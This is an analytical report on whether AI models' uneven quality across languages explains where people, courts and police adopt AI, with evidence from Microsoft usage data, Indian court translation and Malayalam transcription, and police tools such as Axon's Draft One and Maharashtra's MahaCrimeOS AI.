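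Local products could also distort the results. The study counts 19 products, including Chinese, Russian and Korean services but apparently none made in Africa, Central Asia or Southeast Asia. If Uzbeks used a chatbot built in Tashkent, the study would record them as not using AI. The same goes for somebody in Lusaka who texts questions to a health service, even if a language model writes the replies.

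Other omissions would make a language effect look smaller than it is. American AI services face restrictions in Russia, Belarus and Iran, and Microsoft's data from Russia and Iran are incomplete. All three countries are labelled high- or middle-resource and have low recorded use, so they lower the average that low-resource countries are compared with.

Misra and colleagues classified languages as low-resource largely by the amount of text available, and didn't include any measure of how well a model performs in each one. The amount of text was a reasonable stand-in for quality in 2025, but it is less reasonable now that the strongest models do nearly as well on exams in Yoruba as in English. If poor quality kept people away, the gap in AI use should have started to close in countries where people can get those models. Rerunning the study on late-2026 data could help show whether it has.

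### South Korea

Comparing one country with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its wealth, schools and electricity supply stay roughly the same from one year to the next. Microsoft's reports give South Korea as an example. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second half and 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026. According to Nam, it reached 40.6% in the second quarter, which moved the country to 12th in the world, up from 25th a year earlier.

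Microsoft credits models' improved Korean for part of this. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 100. The company concludes that as models improve in more languages, "usage is likely to follow", but it concedes that Korean isn't a low-resource language.

But Microsoft also lists two other causes from about the same time. The government set up a national AI strategy committee, passed a law on AI and pushed AI into schools and public services. And in April 2025, pictures made with ChatGPT in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread across Korean social media and brought in millions of first-time users, who didn't need a model with good Korean to make pictures like these.

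The timing suggests that image generation, more than better language ability, drove the early part of the rise. Microsoft dates the arrival of GPT-4o for all users to April 2025, but OpenAI had published the model's system card in 2024, and Microsoft dates the model to August 2024 in a chart in its later report. Image generation was the new feature in spring 2025. GPT-5 can't account for the early growth either. Microsoft puts the total increase from October 2024 to the second half of 2025 at more than 80%, which implies a starting point of about 17%. Most of the rise from 17% to 30.7% had therefore happened before GPT-5 came out.

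A natural experiment needs a change that affects one group but not a similar one. GPT-5 reached almost every country at once and improved in many languages, so South Korea has no obvious comparison group. Good quality in the national language isn't enough to produce high use, as Japan shows. Models improved a lot in Japanese too, and AI use there also grew quickly. On one hard exam, GPT-5 scored higher in Japanese than in English, 87% to 85%. But in the first quarter of 2026 only about 22% of working-age Japanese used AI, far fewer than in South Korea. Japan ranked 48th, two places below South Africa, which is labelled low-resource and where 23.1% of people used AI, according to IT-Online.

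The wider pattern in Asia is also inconclusive. Microsoft writes that better support for local languages "appears to be" one of the key drivers of growth there. But its list of the fifteen countries where AI use grew fastest after June 2025 is split evenly among those that Misra and colleagues label high-resource, middle and low-resource. The list includes El Salvador, although models were already good at Spanish. Better language support is a more plausible explanation for growth in the five low-resource countries (Mongolia, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Cambodia) than in the others, but all except Mongolia started with under 8% of people using AI, so a small rise in percentage points looks like fast growth.

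A better test would measure how much each major model release improved on the last in each language, then check whether AI use rose more in the countries in whose languages the model improved most. Microsoft has the usage data to do this. In South Korea, AI use rose quickly while a model got better at Korean, but that case alone doesn't show how much of the rise the improvement caused.

### Who the early users are

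National averages also don't show which people in a country use AI. In an article for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Daniel Björkegren argues that early users in poor countries are probably wealthy people who may speak English, French or Chinese. He cites two odd findings from AI companies' reports. In countries where few people use AI, those who do are more likely than users elsewhere to use Anthropic's Claude for programming. The AI also completes requests from less educated countries more successfully. Both findings make sense if the users are mostly software developers and other professionals in the capital.

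This would explain a finding in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that otherwise seems to count against the language explanation. In the fifteen economies with the least internet access, an average of 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries with their own data. In Zambia it was 34%. *Measuring AI Diffusion* concludes that the main obstacle in such places is access, rather than lack of demand. That may be right, but if the Zambians who are online are mostly well-off people who read English, their use of AI doesn't show that it works for someone who speaks only Bemba. The language barrier could matter more as cheaper phones and connections bring people online who have no second language.

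Björkegren wants AI companies to publish the share of requests in each language for each country, along with how often people give up. He notes that a country where 95% of requests are in English would be very different from one where 40% are in local languages, even with the same number of users. He expects a large share of use to be in the major world languages, with some exceptions. These figures would be better evidence than another regression on national averages, because they would show directly whether people avoid AI in a language where it works badly.

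There are some signs that people outside the elite use AI. A group of teachers in Sierra Leone who had a custom chatbot used AI more often than web search, mostly to look up facts (Björkegren et al.). But teachers are among the more educated people in any poor country.

### From chatbots to courts

Microsoft's data mostly exclude the AI systems that courts and police buy, so they are of little use for studying these institutions. A clerk who opens ChatGPT on an office computer counts as a user, just as a student doing homework does, but the data leave out courtroom transcription systems and programs that sort asylum files on a ministry's own machines.

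Individuals and institutions also decide whether to use AI in different ways. A person can try a free chatbot in a minute and switch to English if it does badly in Twi. A court needs a budget, a contract and legal permission, and it can't tell a witness to switch to English. Poor quality in the witness's language could therefore matter much more to a court than to the public, or much less if the tool only has to process what the judges and lawyers say.

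Most chatbot use is typed, but courts and police often need to process speech, where the quality gap between languages is much wider. People in a country could therefore use chatbots often even if its courts had no speech recognition software that could transcribe a hearing.

Kenya's courts moved to adopt AI earlier than the country's overall AI use would suggest. Microsoft estimates that 8.1% of working-age Kenyans used AI in the second half of 2025, less than half the share in Japan, but the judiciary had been preparing to roll out AI transcription since 2024.

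## Which courts adopted AI early, and does language explain it?

Courts did not adopt AI first in the languages it handles best. Since November 2025, trial courts in Kerala, a state in southern India, have had to use AI to transcribe testimony in Malayalam, which speech recognisers handle much worse than Hindi. England's courts were still only testing AI in 2026, in English. Language seems to matter in a weaker way, because a tool has to be good enough to save somebody work, and how good it has to be depends on who would otherwise do that work.

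| Court | Task | Language | Date | Scale and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's Supreme Court | Translating judgments | English into 18 languages | From November 2019 | About 74,000 translations by September 2024; routine |
| Allahabad High Court | Translating judgments | English into Hindi | By 2023 | 100,000 judgments by October 2026; routine |
| Kerala's trial courts | Transcribing witnesses | Malayalam | Pilot February 2025, compulsory from November 2025 | All trial courts; routine, at least on paper |
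| India, national project | Dictating orders, legal research | Research mostly in English | July 2026 | Pilots |
| England and Wales, immigration chamber | Transcribing hearings | English | 2026 | Pilot |
| England and Wales, Crown Court | Research, summaries, case preparation | English | Announced June 2026 | Test |
| Kenya | Transcribing hearings | English and Swahili | From 2024 | Partial, with full roll-out due by mid-2027 |
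| Quebec | Transcribing hearings | French | 2024 | No AI; copyists typed by hand |

### Translating judgments

Most legal text in India is in English, which only about a tenth of Indians read comfortably, according to *MILPaC*, a benchmark for legal translation (Mahapatra, Datta and colleagues, 2023). In November 2019 the Supreme Court launched SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software), which translates English judgments into Indian languages. Progress was slow at first. In early 2023 Supreme Court Observer, a site that follows the court, counted only 2,283 translated judgments, 1,268 of which the court had added on a single day. By September 2024 there were 36,302 translations in Hindi and 37,661 in all other languages combined, according to a government answer to India's upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

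Better software may explain part of that jump, but the court had also started asking for many more translations. A notice from Delhi Courts (2023) records that the Supreme Court wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi by 26 November 2023 and asked the High Courts, the top courts of the states, to set up panels of retired judges, translators and advocates to check the output. Hindi got so many translations because the court gave it priority. It may have done so partly because the software handled Hindi well, but Hindi also has far more speakers than any other Indian language.

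The Allahabad High Court, which serves Uttar Pradesh, reached 100,000 judgments in Hindi in October 2026, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026). Some of that volume probably comes from a rule change. The court used to translate only the judgments it approved for law reports. Since 17 March 2026, its policy has been to translate all other final judgments of three pages or more as well, according to LawChakra's *Major Legal Reform*.

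People still correct the software's output. The Allahabad High Court (2023) offered advocates one rupee per English word to check and correct translations, and in July 2026 it was recruiting more checkers (Allahabad High Court, 2026). At that rate, checking 100,000 judgments would cost 300 million rupees if they averaged 3,000 words each. India's whole e-courts project has set aside 535.7 million rupees for AI and other new technology, according to *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (IANS, 2026). A court can therefore use AI in a language the software handles badly, as long as it pays people to fix the mistakes. Poor quality then raises the cost but may not delay adoption.

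Translating judgments is also less risky than most court work, because a bad translation doesn't change the judgment itself. When the Delhi High Court began publishing SUVAS translations, it said that the English version was the authentic one and that the Hindi was only to help litigants understand it, Bar and Bench reported. A bad translation could still lead someone to misunderstand a judgment and miss the chance to appeal.

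Translating judgments also doesn't reduce the backlog, because those cases are already over. Allahabad contributes more long-pending cases than any other High Court, according to Hindustan Times' *Allahabad HC biggest contributor to backlog of decades-old cases* (2026), and 100,000 translations won't have shortened that queue. The translations were meant to give the public access to judgments. The shortage explanation applies only in that no court had enough human translators to do this without software.

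### Comparing India's High Courts

Comparing India's High Courts is a better test of whether language explains early adoption than comparing countries, because the courts share a constitution, a Supreme Court and much of their technology but serve people who speak different languages. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in the Judicial System* (2025), which the government gave parliament in March 2025, lists 14 of the 25 High Courts as using AI to translate judgments, each into its local language.

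If language quality decided which courts adopted the software, those in Hindi-speaking states should have been ahead, because Hindi has more data than other Indian languages. They weren't. Nine High Courts serve mainly Hindi-speaking areas, and five of them were on the list. Of the other sixteen, nine were on it. Both shares are about 56%. Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh, which are large Hindi-speaking states, were missing, while Sikkim was translating into Nepali. (The High Court of Punjab and Haryana is hard to classify because Haryana speaks Hindi. Moving it to the Hindi group would put that group slightly behind.)

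The north-east is the best evidence that language mattered. Four of the five High Courts there were missing from the list, including those of Manipur and Meghalaya, where many people speak Meitei, Khasi or Garo. Software may have worked too poorly in these languages to be worth using. But three of the four courts have only a handful of judges each, so they may have lacked the staff to run such a project, although Sikkim's court is just as small and did run one.

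Gujarat and Odisha were missing too, but a lack of software is less likely to be the reason there. Mahapatra and colleagues had already tested several translation systems on legal text in Gujarati and Odia, and found that systems from Google, Microsoft and Indian academics did best. Automatic quality scores agreed well with law students' ratings for Hindi but only weakly for most of the other languages. A court working in Odia would therefore have had more trouble checking the quality of its translations without human reviewers.

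The government's list has no start dates or volumes, so a court that had translated ten judgments would count the same as Allahabad. It is still more useful than most evidence on this question because it covers courts that weren't using AI as well as those that were.

### Transcribing witnesses in Kerala

Errors in transcribing testimony can do more harm, because the transcript is the official record and an appeal court may rely on it. Kerala's tool comes from Adalat AI, an Indian nonprofit founded by the lawyer Utkarsh Saxena and the engineer Arghya Bhattacharya. Saxena built it because courts were short of stenographers, and first piloted it in the state of Karnataka in January 2024, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. A summary of a talk about the nonprofit, Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), puts the share of Indian courts without stenographers at 90%. (Saxena gives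 almost the same figure in interviews, so it probably comes from the nonprofit itself.)

Adalat AI's transcription tool began in English and added other languages later. ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing* reports that the tool's first trials in Kerala produced Malayalam transcripts full of errors, and that the judges accepted it only after Adalat AI brought an updated version. Several courts in the district of Ernakulam started a pilot on 1 February 2025, including one that hears cases of sexual violence against women and children. The High Court then ordered all trial courts to use the tool for witness testimony from 1 November, according to Onmanorama (2025).

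If the tool breaks down, a court may ask to use another, but only one that the High Court's IT directorate has approved, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*. Judges must also check every transcript. In its policy, the High Court acknowledges that "most AI tools produce erroneous, incomplete, or biased results", as quoted in Rizwan (2025), *Can AI Comprehend The Complexities Of Indian Courtrooms?*.

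An order to use the tool doesn't prove that every judge complies, and ThePrint found that some older judges in India still resist it. Adalat AI's own counts suggest that use is spreading. Its engineers reported that the tool was in around 15% of India's courtrooms in mid-2025 (Nethil, Mishra and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Offline ASR for Command-Style Dictation in Courtrooms*). By August 2026, the nonprofit claimed over 6,000 courtrooms in 11 states, according to Bar and Bench's *Legal-tech nonprofit Adalat AI joins Y Combinator*. These counts may treat a courtroom that uses the tool once a month the same as one that uses it all day.

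ThePrint described Bihar, where courts record testimony in Hindi, as "next in line" after Kerala. So Kerala had made the tool compulsory while Bihar was still getting started, even though Malayalam is harder for AI than Hindi.

### How many errors can a court put up with?

Adalat AI has published error rates for its openly released speech recognisers. *SCRIBE* (Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on about half an hour of legal passages per language, read aloud by two to four people. The first column of figures below gives the ordinary word error rate. The other columns use the team's own measure and show different kinds of error as a percentage of all the words, numbers and punctuation marks in the text.

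| Language | Word error rate | Ordinary words | Numbers | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 19.3% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Kannada | 38.2% | 16.1% | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| Malayalam | 44.5% | 16.0% | 0.9% | 12.1% |

The standard word error rate overstates speech recognition errors in Malayalam and Kannada because both languages often join neighbouring words. If the recogniser writes two words where the reference transcript has one, this counts as an error even though both spellings are valid. Manohar and colleagues' measure accepts valid joins and separates out the punctuation. On that measure, Malayalam still has nearly twice as many wrong words as Hindi, but a judge could work with the Malayalam transcript.

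The error rates for numbers understate how often numbers are wrong, because they are percentages of the whole text, and most of a text isn't numbers. If numbers made up 4% of the Malayalam passages, an error rate of 0.9% would mean that nearly a quarter of the numbers were wrong. Such errors matter in a criminal court, where writing section 307 instead of section 302 names a different offence.

*Vividh-ASR*, a paper from the nonprofit Adalat AI, reports that the group's best open models had an ordinary word error rate of 15.7% in Hindi and 39.6% in Malayalam on a mix of general recordings. On spontaneous Malayalam, which is closer to how witnesses speak, the rate was 46.1%. Kerala's courts use an Adalat AI product with added legal vocabulary, which may do better than these open models. The nonprofit's chief legal officer told ThePrint that the product stayed 95% accurate while judges in Karnataka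 talked fast and tried to confuse it, but that was a sales demonstration, and a careful test could give a very different number.

None of these tests includes English. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) tested recognisers on medical speech and found that Google's Gemini had an error rate of 14.2% in English, 18.5% in Hindi and 35.0% in Kannada. The Kannada figure is probably inflated in the same way as Adalat AI's. Still, if courts had adopted transcription in order of quality, English would have come first, then Hindi, with Kannada and Malayalam some time later.

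Manohar and colleagues point out that a recogniser replaces typing only when correcting its draft is faster than typing from scratch. Suppose typing takes *t* seconds a word, reading the draft takes *r* seconds a word, and fixing an error takes *c* seconds. With an error rate of *e*, the tool saves time if *r* + *ce* < *t*, so *e* must be below (*t* − *r*)/*c*.

If reading takes 0.4 seconds a word and each correction takes 8 seconds, a stenographer who types 60 words a minute saves time only if the tool gets fewer than 7.5% of the words wrong. A judge who writes by hand at 20 words a minute would save time with an error rate of up to 32.5%. These speeds are guesses, but with them, the Hindi model would slow down a court that has a good stenographer, while the Malayalam model would help a judge who has none. A tool's usefulness therefore depends on staffing as well as quality, because a court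 that is short of staff can use a worse tool.

A young judge in Patna, the capital of Bihar, told ThePrint that he had no stenographer and had to write down testimony himself in Hindi, although he had trained mostly in English. Another judge kept sending him photographs of his own handwriting to ask what it said. With the AI tool, he now gets through eight cases a day instead of four. This is one judge's account, but even a mediocre transcript would be better than illegible handwriting.

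The formula measures only time, though, so it leaves out errors that nobody notices, since these take no time to fix. Leah Verghese, a lawyer at the Indian civil society organisation DAKSH, has warned that a transcription tool could turn a claimant's name, Noel, into "no". Verghese told Rizwan that if a tool's training data lacks some communities' dialects, the tool may repeatedly misrecord people from those communities. A judge who saves four hours a day may spend little of that time checking for such errors.

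### Research, drafting and deciding

In India, official tools that help judges with research or drafting have spread more slowly than translation and transcription tools. On 31 July 2026 the law minister told parliament that the Legal Research Analysis Assistant and Digital Courts 2.1 were still in pilot, according to IANS. The first searches documents for relevant law. The second is a case-management platform where judges can dictate orders and have them translated. Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government briefing from February, says that SUPACE, an older system for finding precedents and facts, is still experimental and that judges don't use it regularly.

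AI's uneven quality across languages can't explain why Indian courts adopted it for legal research later than for transcription in Malayalam. Legal research in India is mostly in English, which AI handles better, so it should have come first. The likelier reason for the delay is that research bears more directly on the judge's decision. A judge can check a doubtful transcript against the recording, but may not notice that a summary has left out a decisive precedent.

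Digital Courts 2.1 is a different case because it offers dictation, which is a form of transcription. It was still being piloted months after Kerala had made Adalat AI's tool compulsory for a harder transcription task. This may be because Adalat AI, a nonprofit, could persuade one High Court at a time, while the government's technology centre was building a platform for the whole country.

Indian courts tend to adopt AI translation and transcription early and research tools late, both in English and in languages that AI handles less well. The Supreme Court works in English. According to the Press Information Bureau, it already publishes AI transcripts of oral arguments in its constitutional cases and is extending this to ordinary hearing days. It is still testing its research tools.

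The official record is also incomplete. ThePrint found that stenographers, typists and lawyers already use ChatGPT and Perplexity for research and grammar. If they do this mainly in English, AI-assisted research may have spread early where language quality was good, without any court announcing it.

No Indian court has handed decisions over to AI, and draft rules from June 2026 would forbid it, according to Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*. But in November 2026 Joymalya Bagchi, a Supreme Court judge, suggested AI courts that would sit around the clock to grant divorces by mutual consent. He cited the backlog of over 50 million cases, Rajput (2026) reports in *अदालत में अब 24 घंटे होगी सुनवाई*.

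The AI that litigants use directly may have the fewest checks. In February 2026 Adalat AI launched a national WhatsApp helpline that runs on Claude (Anthropic, 2026). It gives people updates on their cases and translates, summarises and answers questions about legal documents in Indian languages. The answers are instant, so presumably nobody reviews them first. Someone who needs a summary in Hindi or Telugu may not be able to check it against the English original.

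### Richer courts that waited

England and Wales have money and good AI quality in English, but their courts are not well ahead of Kerala's in adopting AI. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice, citing the backlog, announced that it would test AI assistants for Crown Court judges. The assistants would summarise documents, research precedents and identify cases ready for trial. The ministry promised "highly controlled" testing before any wider use and no role for AI in judges' decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The Criminal Bar Association's vice-chairman said that AI tools shouldn't be used without checks and were no substitute for judges and qualified lawyers.

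As for transcription, English courts already have paid contractors, so they need a much more accurate tool than a judge in Patna does.

Quebec is harder to explain. Its courts still hadn't adopted AI in 2024, even though they work mostly in French, a language with plenty of data, in a rich country, and qualified court reporters were in short supply. Copyists were typing out hearings by hand from recordings, some of which arrived by post on CD-ROM, according to *The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems* (2024). Part of the reason may be the law, since a transcript counts as evidence only if an official court reporter has certified it. A court could use a machine draft, but it would still have to pay a reporter to certify it.

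Brazil and China would add less to this comparison than their size suggests, because both have a well-resourced language and a large state budget for technology. Estonia would be a better test because it is wealthy and highly digital, but its language has only about a million speakers.

### Which explanation fits best?

AI's quality in a language poorly predicts which courts adopt it first, but there does seem to be a minimum standard. Kerala's judges turned to the tool only once its Malayalam had improved. According to Adalat AI, OpenAI's Whisper often had an error rate above 100% in Malayalam without further training, which would have made it unusable in any court. Above that minimum, gains in quality seem to have had little effect on the order in which courts adopted AI.

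Staff shortages explain well why courts first used Adalat AI to do the work of missing stenographers. They may also explain some differences between countries, since India has roughly one pending case for every 30 people and Kenya roughly one for every 100. They explain less about which Indian courts adopted the tool first, because most courts in India are short of staff. If the worst-staffed courts had gone first, Bihar would probably have made the tool compulsory before Kerala did.

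That leaves the decisions of particular institutions, which fall under the capacity explanation. Kerala's High Court issued an order, and Allahabad's set up a translation unit and paid people to correct its output. But "political will" is an explanation that can fit any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure how keen each High Court was before it adopted AI, for instance from its earlier record on electronic filing.

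Money seems to matter less here than one would expect. Verghese notes that courts often get AI tools for free and choose them informally, sometimes after contact with a particular vendor, with no standard way to assess them. Foundations and company donations fund Adalat AI. The order in which states adopted its tool may partly reflect where its staff knew a judge.

The reverse explanation, that people decide to use AI in courts first and work on the language afterwards, fits India better than it fits most places. The Supreme Court launched its own translation software in nine languages and later extended it to 18. After deciding to work in courts in several states where accuracy depended on regional dialects, Adalat AI brought in native speakers. When Kerala's High Court launched the transcription tool, it published a glossary of 6,375 legal terms in Malayalam, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala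 HC launches Malayalam legal glossary, voice-to-text platform to record witness statements* (2025).

### The courts nobody hears about

All of this evidence depends on which courts make the news. High Courts hold launches when they start using AI, but have no reason to tell anyone when they try a tool and drop it. The government's list of High Courts avoids part of this problem, because the government gave it in reply to a member of parliament who had asked how many courts were using AI translation. But the list doesn't cover tools that failed. In the same reply, the ministry said that nobody had assessed the impact of AI in the courts.

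Unreported failures probably make the quality explanation look weaker than it is. Kerala's bad first transcripts became public as part of a success story, because Adalat AI later supplied a better version. If a court in Manipur had tried a Meitei speech recogniser, found the transcripts useless and gone back to typing, it would look the same as a court that had never been interested in AI.

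## Does police use of AI follow language quality?

Police use of AI follows language quality only loosely. By 2022, governments in at least 78 countries, with a wide range of languages among them, had face recognition in public places, while the best-known tool for writing police reports came out in 2024 in the United States, in English. Uneven quality across languages could explain this pattern, but so could the newness of report-writing tools and companies' habit of selling at home first. And by late 2026, police in two Indian states were trying out similar tools in Indian languages.

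Policing is a useful test because police use both tools that depend on language and tools that don't. The language tools draft reports from body-camera audio, transcribe interviews or search seized messages. The others include face recognition, number-plate readers and programs that use the places and dates of past crimes to predict where new ones will happen. If AI's quality in each language decides where police use it first, the language tools should appear first in high-resource languages, but the other tools needn't follow that pattern.

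### Cameras

The best-known count of surveillance AI is an index by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The first edition, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), used sources covering 75 countries. The latest update, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022), looked at 179 countries and found that at least 97 governments used AI for public surveillance. Of these, 78 had public face recognition, 69 had "smart policing", 64 had smart-city or safe-city platforms and 38 monitored social media.

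Of these four, only social media monitoring clearly depends on language, and about half as many countries had it as had face recognition. This supports the quality explanation only weakly, because some monitoring matches keywords or maps who follows whom, which works in any language. Feldstein also relied on public sources, which may undercount monitoring because it is much easier to hide than a street camera.

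In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), MIT economist Beraja, Kao and two colleagues used the index's bibliography to build a larger dataset. They confirmed 313 international deals from the bibliography's 1,300 sources, then searched the websites and news coverage of the companies involved and of other surveillance companies from a financial database. Software picked out the likely deals and people checked them. This produced 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had 250 and the United States 215.

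The researchers asked whether China sells surveillance AI to more countries than one would expect from its other exports. In simplified form, they estimated

trade = β₀ + β₁·China + β₂·AI + β₃·(China × AI) + controls

where "trade" is 1 if two countries trade in a given technology and 0 if they don't. China × AI is 1 only when the exporter is China and the technology is surveillance AI, so β₃ measures China's extra tendency to export it, beyond its general tendency to export advanced technology. The estimate was 47 percentage points. When they controlled for whether the two countries shared a language, a legal system or a religion, it was 46.

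This suggests that China's lead doesn't come from a common language, but it provides little evidence on whether AI's quality in a language affects where police use it. The control records whether buyer and seller share a language, and a Chinese company can sell cameras to Laos whether or not AI works in Lao. Nobody seems to have added a measure of AI's quality in each importer's language to these data, which would be a fairly easy test.

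Politics predicts the deals better. Compared with its other technology exports, China was about 22 points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. Those governments were also more likely to buy it from China in years of protest and other unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that purchases were already rising before the unrest, which makes it more likely that the unrest caused them. (Mature democracies still buy more surveillance AI overall, with an average of 18 deals each compared with 8.5, partly because they are richer.)

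One of the deals was for a Huawei "safe city" system in 2015 in Laos, which Misra and colleagues label a low-resource country. That was seven years before ChatGPT came out. The government there could buy cameras that worked reasonably well long before it could have bought software to write a police report in Lao.

### Report writing started in English

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One, a tool for drafting police reports, in April 2024, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at Axon, explains how it works. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a report. Where the transcript lacks something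 the report needs, the model leaves a marked gap. The officer has to fill the gaps, edit the draft and sign it.

After searching for suspects with a police dog for nearly an hour, an Oklahoma City sergeant used Draft One to write a report that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes (Fortune, 2024). By February 2025, 326 police agencies were piloting the system. That spring, Axon announced in *Unlocking Next-Generation Productivity in the Field With Axon AI* (2025) that Draft One had contributed to over 100,000 incident reports. If those 326 agencies wrote all of them, each wrote about 300 on average, or less than one a day, so many agencies were probably using it lightly.

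Draft One still works only in English, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), although the company plans to add other languages. The one exception listed in an Axon newsletter (2025) is Spanish audio, from which the tool can write an English draft. For other languages, the guide advises officers who can translate to do so out loud, so that the camera records the English. The report is then based on the officer's translation. If the officer makes a mistake, the draft will repeat it in fluent English, and somebody would have to go back to the recording to find it.

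Axon's separate transcription tool covers more languages. Its guide (Axon, 2026) lists full support for Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. More than 50 other languages are in a public test version, with a warning that accuracy may not be acceptable for some groups of speakers.

This list seems to reflect where Axon has customers more than language quality. All seven languages have plenty of data, which fits the quality explanation, but so do Mandarin and Russian, and neither is on the list. According to release notes from Axon (2026), the company runs separate versions of its service for the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, South America, the Netherlands, Germany and the rest of Europe.

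The same notes contain better evidence that the home market matters. In July 2026 Axon introduced Lead Lock, which lets investigators ask questions about the documents and recordings in a case and points out contradictions between statements. Only American customers could get it at first, with other regions "coming soon". AI works about as well in English for British police as for American police, so language can't explain why the British had to wait.

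### Does it work in English?

The independent evidence that Draft One saves time or improves reports is weak, even in English. Axon's own figures are favourable. Officers who used the system estimated that it saved them 22 minutes a report, or about 42% of the usual time. In a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, 24 experts gave those written with Draft One an average of 4.06 out of 5 and the others 3.93. The difference was statistically significant for terminology and coherence, but not for completeness, neutrality or objectivity. The experts didn't score factual accuracy.

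Early users also reported large time savings. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster. But Axon turns the tool off by default for felonies and incidents that end in an arrest, although agencies can turn it back on. If Fort Collins kept that setting, the reports written with Draft One covered only minor incidents, while the others included serious ones, which take longer to write up anyway.

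*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a randomised trial. It covered 85 people in the patrol division of a police department, which was in New Hampshire according to KQED. Officers with Draft One wrote no faster than the others. A trial this small could have missed a modest time saving, but probably not one of 40%. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because checking the drafts took up the time saved in writing them, according to EFF, an American digital rights group.

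In a later study, 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. They couldn't tell which reports had used AI, but they rated those lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, according to a summary by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation that campaigns against these tools. The p-value was 0.038, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the officers rated five qualities. With five independent measures, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one result below 0.05 by luck. Still, nobody outside the company seems to have found that Draft One makes reports more accurate.

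Hundreds of agencies tried Draft One before anyone independent had shown that it helped. This weakens the quality explanation, which assumes that agencies adopt a tool because it works well. They may have adopted Draft One because it seemed to work well, or because Axon already supplied their cameras and sold it as an add-on.

The transcripts aren't very accurate either. Axon says its transcription of police recordings is 80% accurate on average, so about one word in five is wrong, though it does much better on clear audio. The best recogniser in the *AfriVox-v2* tests got 27% of the words wrong on unscripted Yoruba. It would surely do worse on body-camera audio in Yoruba, but American police already put up with frequent errors.

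### Marathi and Telugu

Police in Maharashtra, the Indian state that includes Mumbai, have at least two language-dependent systems. One, MahaCrimeOS AI, handles cybercrime cases. CyberEye, an Indian company, built it on Microsoft's cloud with MARVEL, a company the state government set up to develop AI. According to Microsoft, MARVEL configured an existing CyberEye product in Marathi, the state's main language. The system takes complaints as audio, images, documents or handwritten notes, extracts the important details and suggests how to investigate.

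In December 2025, MahaCrimeOS AI was live in 23 police stations around Nagpur, and Maharashtra's chief minister proposed extending it to all 1,100 stations in the state, according to Microsoft's *Maharashtra leads India's AI-powered cybercrime fight* (2025). Outlook Business described the proposal as a roll-out in its headline, *Maharashtra Rolls Out Microsoft-Powered MahaCrimeOS AI to All 1,100 Police Stations*. A list of early adopters compiled from headlines would have included 1,100 stations instead of 23. The police used the Nagpur pilot to refine the system, but neither Microsoft nor the state appears to have published error rates in Marathi.

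Police in Beed, a district in the same state, developed their own system, DeepEye AI. It turns speech, phone calls, emails or scanned paper into draft first information reports, the documents with which Indian police open a criminal case, and suggests which offences to list. Gajbhiye (2026) reports in *DeepEye AI* that the police trained it on every first information report in the district since 2017 and on more than 800 charge sheets. Most of these documents are presumably in Marathi.

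DeepEye AI passed a state evaluation in July 2026. Three experts, from a private AI company, a government computing centre and a science institute, reviewed 65 test cases and inspected the server room in one day. If they worked eight hours, they had at most seven and a half minutes per case. In a press release, the police described the panel as satisfied but apparently gave no error rate. Even if the system handled all 65 cases perfectly, its true failure rate could be as high as about 4.5% (at 95% confidence), or one report in 22. The panel may also have applied a lenient standard, since seven minutes is hardly enough to check a draft against a long recording and the criminal code.

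Beed's police say that a first information report takes three to four hours by hand and three to four minutes with DeepEye AI. If that is roughly right, an officer could spend an hour correcting a bad draft and still save time, which an American officer who normally writes a report in half an hour could not. As with Kerala's courts, a tool that makes more errors can be more useful where the work it replaces is slower. But no Indian police station has had a trial like the one in New Hampshire, and the time savings that American police claimed mostly disappeared when researchers measured them.

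Police in Hyderabad, where the main local language is Telugu, plan to go further. They have been turning Panjagutta police station into what they call India's first AI police station, and planned to launch it as a pilot in the first week of December 2026. According to webindia123's *Hyderabad's Panjagutta to become India's first AI Police Station* (2026), a kiosk at reception takes complaints in nearly ten languages and translates them into the local language. It also reports that AI is supposed to help with everything from the first report to the charge sheet. The police want to examine the results before extending the system statewide, but they haven't announced how they will measure them.

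### Comparing the two maps

| System | Does it depend on language? | Known use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public face recognition | No | 78 countries | By 2022 |
| Social media surveillance | Mostly | 38 countries | By 2022 |
| Draft One | Yes, English | 326 agencies in pilots | February 2025 |
| MahaCrimeOS AI | Yes, including Marathi | 23 stations | December 2025 |
| DeepEye AI | Yes, presumably Marathi | One district, after a one-day evaluation | July 2026 |
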